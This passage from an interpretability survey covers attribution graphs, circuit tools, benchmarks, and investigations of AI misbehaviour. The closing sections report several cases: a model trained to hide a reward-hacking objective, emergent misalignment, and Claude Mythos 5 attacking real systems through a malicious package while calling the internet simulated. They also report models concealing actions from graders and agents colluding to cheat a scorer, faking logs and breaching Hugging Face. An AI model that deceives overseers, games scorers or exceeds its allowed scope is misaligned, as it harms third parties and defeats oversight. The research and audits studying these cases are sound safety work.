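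Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting the attention score itself. Before softmax, the score depends on the product of the residual streams at two positions, the query position $q$ and the key position $k$. If sparse autoencoder features $f_i$ have strengths $a_i$ at $q$ and $b_i$ at $k$, then

$$\text{score} = h_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, f_i^{\top} W_{QK} f_j + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

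Each term shows how much a pair of features raises or lowers the score. In the "Sally" example, the heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier head has marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. When the researchers reversed that mark within the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. On a multiple-choice question, the corresponding heads attend to features that mark an option as correct.

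This extension uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so effects through the MLPs are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. It also explains individual attention scores rather than the competition between them. A head may attend to one position mainly because the scores elsewhere are low, and researchers still have to check for that by hand.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may answer a question because a "can't answer" feature has been switched off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about a real person and an invented one. Error terms can also dominate a graph. When a request was written with scrambled letters and capitals, almost all the nodes at those words were errors.

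A researcher has to look at more than one prompt to find out what an attention head does in general. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present *HeadVis*, a browser that shows the texts on which a head is most active, where it attends and which pairs of features are responsible. They found that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. A head in Claude 3.5 Haiku known for measuring line width also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the parts of long words. Among years, it attends strongly only on those from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs revealed.

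Another head seemed to connect people and places with no clear pattern until the researchers tested it on sentences they had written themselves. Each sentence listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of 185 such sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, so this is probably only part of what the head does.

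A hosted version of HeadVis covers all the heads in Gemma 3 1B and some in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The public code contains only the interface, so users have to supply their own code to compute the data. The public interface also doesn't let users type in new sentences, which was essential for finding the odd-one-out pattern. Anthropic's *headvis* describes the code as an unmaintained reference implementation.

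### Making graphs with circuit-tracer

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that builds attribution graphs for open models. The following code computes one for the Dallas prompt:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute(
    model=model,
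    prompt="Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is")
```

By default, the graph explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. It can also explain the difference between two logits, such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento". Once the graph is pruned, the user opens it in a browser, clicks on features to see their top examples, and groups them into supernodes. To test the result, the user can call `model.feature_intervention`, which sets chosen features to new values and returns the new logits.

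The transcoders used by *circuit-tracer* are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk until it needs them (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025). This lets Gemma 2 2B run on a free cloud GPU with 15 GB of memory. Long prompts remain difficult because the number of active features grows with the length of the text.

The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists transcoders for models up to Gemma 3 27B, though the larger Gemma models need an experimental version that runs on nnsight. Most of the listed transcoders cover one layer each, so their graphs tend to have longer paths than Anthropic's. The *CLT-Forge* library trains cross-layer transcoders and uses circuit-tracer to build graphs from them (*CLT-Forge*, 2026).

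Neuronpedia offers the same functions, including interventions on Gemma 2 2B, without installation. In April 2026 it added graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Neuronpedia with Gemma 2 2B is the easiest choice for a first attempt at the Dallas prompt.

Grouping features by hand takes the most time, and language models can now do much of it. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a model the descriptions of the features in each graph and asked it to group them into supernodes. The model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. It may have relied on facts from its training, such as Dallas being in Texas, so the groups still need testing by intervention. *ADAG* (2026) describes a similar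 system that works on circuits of neurons and also writes the descriptions.

### Comparing circuit methods on a benchmark

Until recently, researchers usually tested a new method on their own tasks with their own measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, provides shared tasks and measures. Its four tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The main models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

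One track of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness, defined in the previous section, for circuits of many sizes, so a method can't gain by choosing a convenient size. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

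CPR is higher for circuits that do the task better, and CMD is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model. A circuit can do better than the full model if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. If $f$ were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5, a good score, and CMD would be 0.5, a poor one. Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best on this track.

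The other track tests methods for finding where a model represents a variable, such as the state in the Dallas prompt. Each method proposes a location and a set of directions or features. If the proposal is right, copying their values from the Oakland prompt to the Dallas prompt should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from pairs of prompts like these, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. The comparison favours methods trained for the chosen variable, but that doesn't explain why the autoencoder features failed to beat the ordinary dimensions, which had no such training either.

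The BlackboxNLP shared task, a 2025 competition, invited improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams on the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another recalculated the scores on different samples of prompts, discarded connections whose effect changed sign, and controlled the proportion of connections that help the right answer. The table compares these two teams' methods with older ones on the name task.

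| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Connections with stable signs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

Random circuits had CMDs of 0.75 and 0.72, so EAP-IG's CMD already left little room for improvement. The gains in CPR are larger. However, the team that averaged methods tested only the two smallest models, and selecting stable connections did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

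A good score also doesn't mean that a method found the right connections. In a small model trained to use a known circuit, the best method in the report distinguished the circuit's connections from the others with an AUROC of 0.81.

On the variable track, one team made substantial gains by using non-linear functions instead of linear directions. But such a function, like a powerful probe, may itself compute the variable rather than find it in the model.

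### Different circuits for the same task

Suppose three components each add 2 to the logit of "Austin", and without them the highest competing token's logit is 1 higher. Any one of the three is enough to produce the right answer, so a search for the smallest circuit could return any of them. Each result would reproduce the behaviour, but it would be an incomplete explanation because it omits the other two components.

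Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 in very small networks trained on logical functions. They found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and circuits that fitted more than one algorithm. Chen and colleagues showed in May 2026 that the problem also arises in language models. After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing its connections:

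$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} p_e,$$

where $E$ is the set of all connections, $R$ is the circuit already found, and $p_e$ is the probability that the new circuit includes connection $e$.

For the name task in GPT-2, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right name the higher score every time, even with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appeared in at least one of the two circuits. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. As the search continued to 20 circuits, the number of connections common to all of them kept falling. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three connections. They could exclude any one of the three and still find other good circuits.

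They conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation, but the experiments don't fully establish this. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for choosing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit therefore either needs the connections it shares with the first or works only when the rest of the model is off. Choosing among 32,491 connections is also a form of training, and it may assemble a subnetwork that can do the task even though the model never uses it that way. The accuracy measure is also lenient because it only requires the right name to be more probable than the wrong one.

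On either reading, a circuit cannot be called "the" mechanism for a task just because it is small and faithful. Experiments can still support narrower claims. If the model still performs the task when activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from altered prompts, the circuit is sufficient under those conditions. If ablating the circuit in the full model destroys the behaviour, at least part of the circuit is necessary. Repeating the search with other prompts, other random seeds and a penalty for overlap shows which parts recur.

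Claims about intermediate steps, such as the claim that a model identifies the state before the capital, depend less on the exact connections, because several sets of connections could carry the same information. The state-swapping test applies whichever connections are involved.

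## Using the methods to investigate unwanted behaviour

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose a behaviour because it was easy to analyse. An investigation of unwanted behaviour starts from an incident, and the cause could be the prompt, the training data or the model's reasoning. Investigators therefore combine several methods.

Suppose an assistant answers "Austin" to the Dallas question, but often answers "Houston" if the user adds "I'm fairly sure it's Houston". An investigation of this invented case could have six steps:

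1. Reproduce the behaviour. In 200 samples of each prompt, the model answers "Houston" 60% of the time with the remark and 1% without it.
2. Vary the prompt. The researcher tries "I once lived in Houston", then attributes the claim to a friend who is often wrong.
3. List rival explanations. The word "Houston" may simply make that token more likely, the model may treat the claim as information, or it may represent the right answer and agree with the user anyway.
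4. Look inside for evidence that separates them. If J-lens readings still show "Austin" in runs that end in "Houston", the user's claim has not replaced the right answer.
5. Intervene. The researcher subtracts a direction for agreeing with users, and compares the result with random directions of the same length.
6. Report what would have changed the conclusion. For example, if "I once lived in Houston" had caused just as many errors, agreement with the user would have been a poor explanation.

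The first three steps require only the ability to run the model, and sometimes they settle the matter.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find an objective that other researchers had planted in a model. Like the model in the Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) audits described earlier, it had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. It also exploited five biases that its training had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a set of separate habits.

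Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoder features, adversarial prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed. The later NLA audits better separate the effect of internal methods from that of data access, since the NLA's benefit disappeared when agents could search the documents describing the fictional biases. A real case may have no such documents and no hidden objective.

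In a follow-up study of eight techniques, Marks and colleagues got some of the best clues from unusual prompts. When they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, its output sometimes included information that it concealed when writing as the assistant.

### Persona features and broad misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

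They first finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one of eight subjects, such as health or car maintenance, and trained control models on correct answers. On 44 test prompts, wrong answers in any subject caused broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, although the only training signal was a score for each answer. A score carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training was strengthening something the model already represented. To look for it, they compared the activations of GPT-4o before and after finetuning:

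1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer, using text from pretraining.
2. They ran both versions of the model on the test prompts $E$ and calculated how much each feature's average strength had changed:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \in E}\big[z_j^{\text{after}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in E}\big[z_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big].$$

3. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original model with each, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.
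4. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment and examined the texts that activated them.

Several of the ten represented misaligned characters. Adding the most effective one, labelled "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models.

The models' answers had shown that the misalignment spread, but not why. Some of o3-mini's written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona", which also suggested that a persona was responsible. With the features, researchers could test this explanation by intervention, and could test it in GPT-4o, which writes no such reasoning. The features could also serve as a warning, since the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the sampled answers did. Repairing the model did not require the features, since finetuning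 on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

Ten features chosen from 1,000 for their steering effects are bound to look powerful. The better evidence is that the same features also worked in reverse and in several separately finetuned models. Later work added stronger controls. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any misaligned training and compared them with random subspaces of the same size. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

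### Claude Mythos 5 and the "simulated" internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's live database.

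The model kept calling the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Anthropic at first accepted this and reported in July that the model had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew that claim as too strong. The model might have made an honest mistake, interpreted the evidence in a biased way, or not cared whether the systems were real. To find out which, the researchers questioned the model at many points in the transcript and reran it from several points after altering the text.

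| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Show each tool output on its own to a separate copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of outputs to be signs of a real system; the original reasoning did so for 1% of actions |
| Add clues that the internet is real, just before the model commits to the upload | Statements that it may be real rose from about 11% to 88%; harmful actions stayed at about 45% |
| State outright that the host is on the public internet | Attempts to upload by the original route fell to 0% |
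| Remind the model which systems are in scope | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Say that the answer to a follow-up question is private | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |

An honest mistake fits poorly with the first result, because the same model could recognise the evidence when shown it without the preceding context. That explanation would have been much stronger if the separate copies had also believed the outputs were simulated. Complete indifference doesn't fit either, since an unambiguous statement stopped the original plan. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless. The effect of the reminders suggests that the model also tended to continue with whatever it was already doing.

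The internal evidence was much weaker. The researchers applied an NLA to 234 actions for which the written reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's explanation described the environment as real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The researchers also used a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

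Both results could mean that the model had unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive. The environment was real, so an explanation that mentions a "real Stripe Checkout page" may describe the page rather than the model's belief about it. Applying the NLA to similar reasoning in a genuine simulation would show how often its explanations include "real" when the environment is not. The NLA also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but those answers did give reasons for continuing, so the phrase may only summarise the text.

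Anthropic therefore learned most of what it did from the questioning and the reruns, and the NLA and the lens added a hint. A better internal method would still be valuable, because a monitor that read the chain of thought would have missed this attack. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

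A second investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed in October. It concerns tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

### Test awareness and concealment in system cards

Anthropic also uses evidence from model internals in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises an experiment from the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but in over 80% of them its responses expressed suspicion of a test. Researchers then steered it away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, such as the difference between its activations for "The following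 is a fictional scenario" and for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Steering away from some of these directions raised the misbehaviour rate to 8% or 9%, while steering with random directions had no such effect.

The transcripts alone would have supported a rate of zero for the unwanted behaviour. Steering showed that part of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test, though the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

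Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview extends this work to reinforcement learning transcripts, with large-scale monitoring of activations and measurements of the model's unspoken awareness of graders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the internal tools indicated in one training episode that the model was working out how to hide its actions from a grader, although its written reasoning did not mention this. Features related to concealment were also active during some forbidden actions. These signs of an attempt to hide the actions would not have been visible in the transcripts alone. As with other feature labels, "concealment" may not accurately describe what the features represent.

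### Investigating without the model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Three investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

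*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw chains of thought. It reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat through an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

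The transcripts were enough to reconstruct what happened and how the agents coordinated. Readings of individual activations would have shown little of this. Transcripts are less reliable as evidence of motives. Some agents had tried to falsify the record, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool outputs. The fakes that the investigators found were obvious tests, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original logs. But even a genuine chain of thought can be a rationalisation, as the Mythos 5 case suggests.

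Anthropic could rerun its models with altered evidence, but METR's investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, an internal research model. Henry quotes METR as saying that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers could not query it either. So nobody could check whether a clear reminder of scope would have stopped the agents, or compare the agents' stated reasons with their activations. Henry also notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report.

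METR has since called for companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that investigators would try to determine which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. To answer the second question, they would need training data and saved copies of the model as well as transcripts.

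### What the work is for

The laboratories have increasingly directed interpretability research towards problems like these. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it would work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, choose those where its skills give it an advantage, and measure progress with experiments. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

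Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on decomposing models completely into interpretable parts, and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One main reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other is that incidents are increasing, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team will continue basic research on how models reason and generalise.

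Cammarata still argues for understanding whole networks, because neurons turned out to be far more readable than researchers had feared. On this view, AI agents could now run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale that was impossible when the field turned to learned features. If this succeeded, it could reveal whether a model contains any harmful mechanism that nobody thought to look for, which targeted methods cannot do. The evidence for very large models is still preliminary. Henry points out that the essay's one graph from a trillion-parameter model covers a hand-picked part of that model.

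Neel Nanda doubts that interpretability can guarantee that a model is safe. In the essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that it may produce convincing evidence that a model is misaligned, but that finding no such evidence doesn't show that the model is safe, because every current method leaves part of the computation unexplained.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how unequal the two results are. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit detects 15% of those, about the success rate of the agents with an NLA. Suppose it also wrongly accuses 1% of the other models. The probability that an accused model has a hidden objective is

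$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.15}{0.10 \times 0.15 + 0.90 \times 0.01} = 62.5\%.$$

If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only from 10% to 8.7%. Nanda therefore recommends interpretability as one of several safeguards, useful if it catches some problems that the others miss.

### Goodfire and OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The protocols cover conversations with employees, disputes, publication, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

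Goodfire and Transluce specialise in looking inside models, so the programme could supply what the Hugging Face investigation lacked, provided the assessors can run the models and read their activations. Goodfire has already done related work on OLMo, an open model developed by the institute Ai2. Ai2 reported in September that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in the model's training data and tested targeted fixes.

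The rules on conflicts of interest will matter for Goodfire. Anthropic has invested in it, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times as staff tried to understand the summer's security breaches.
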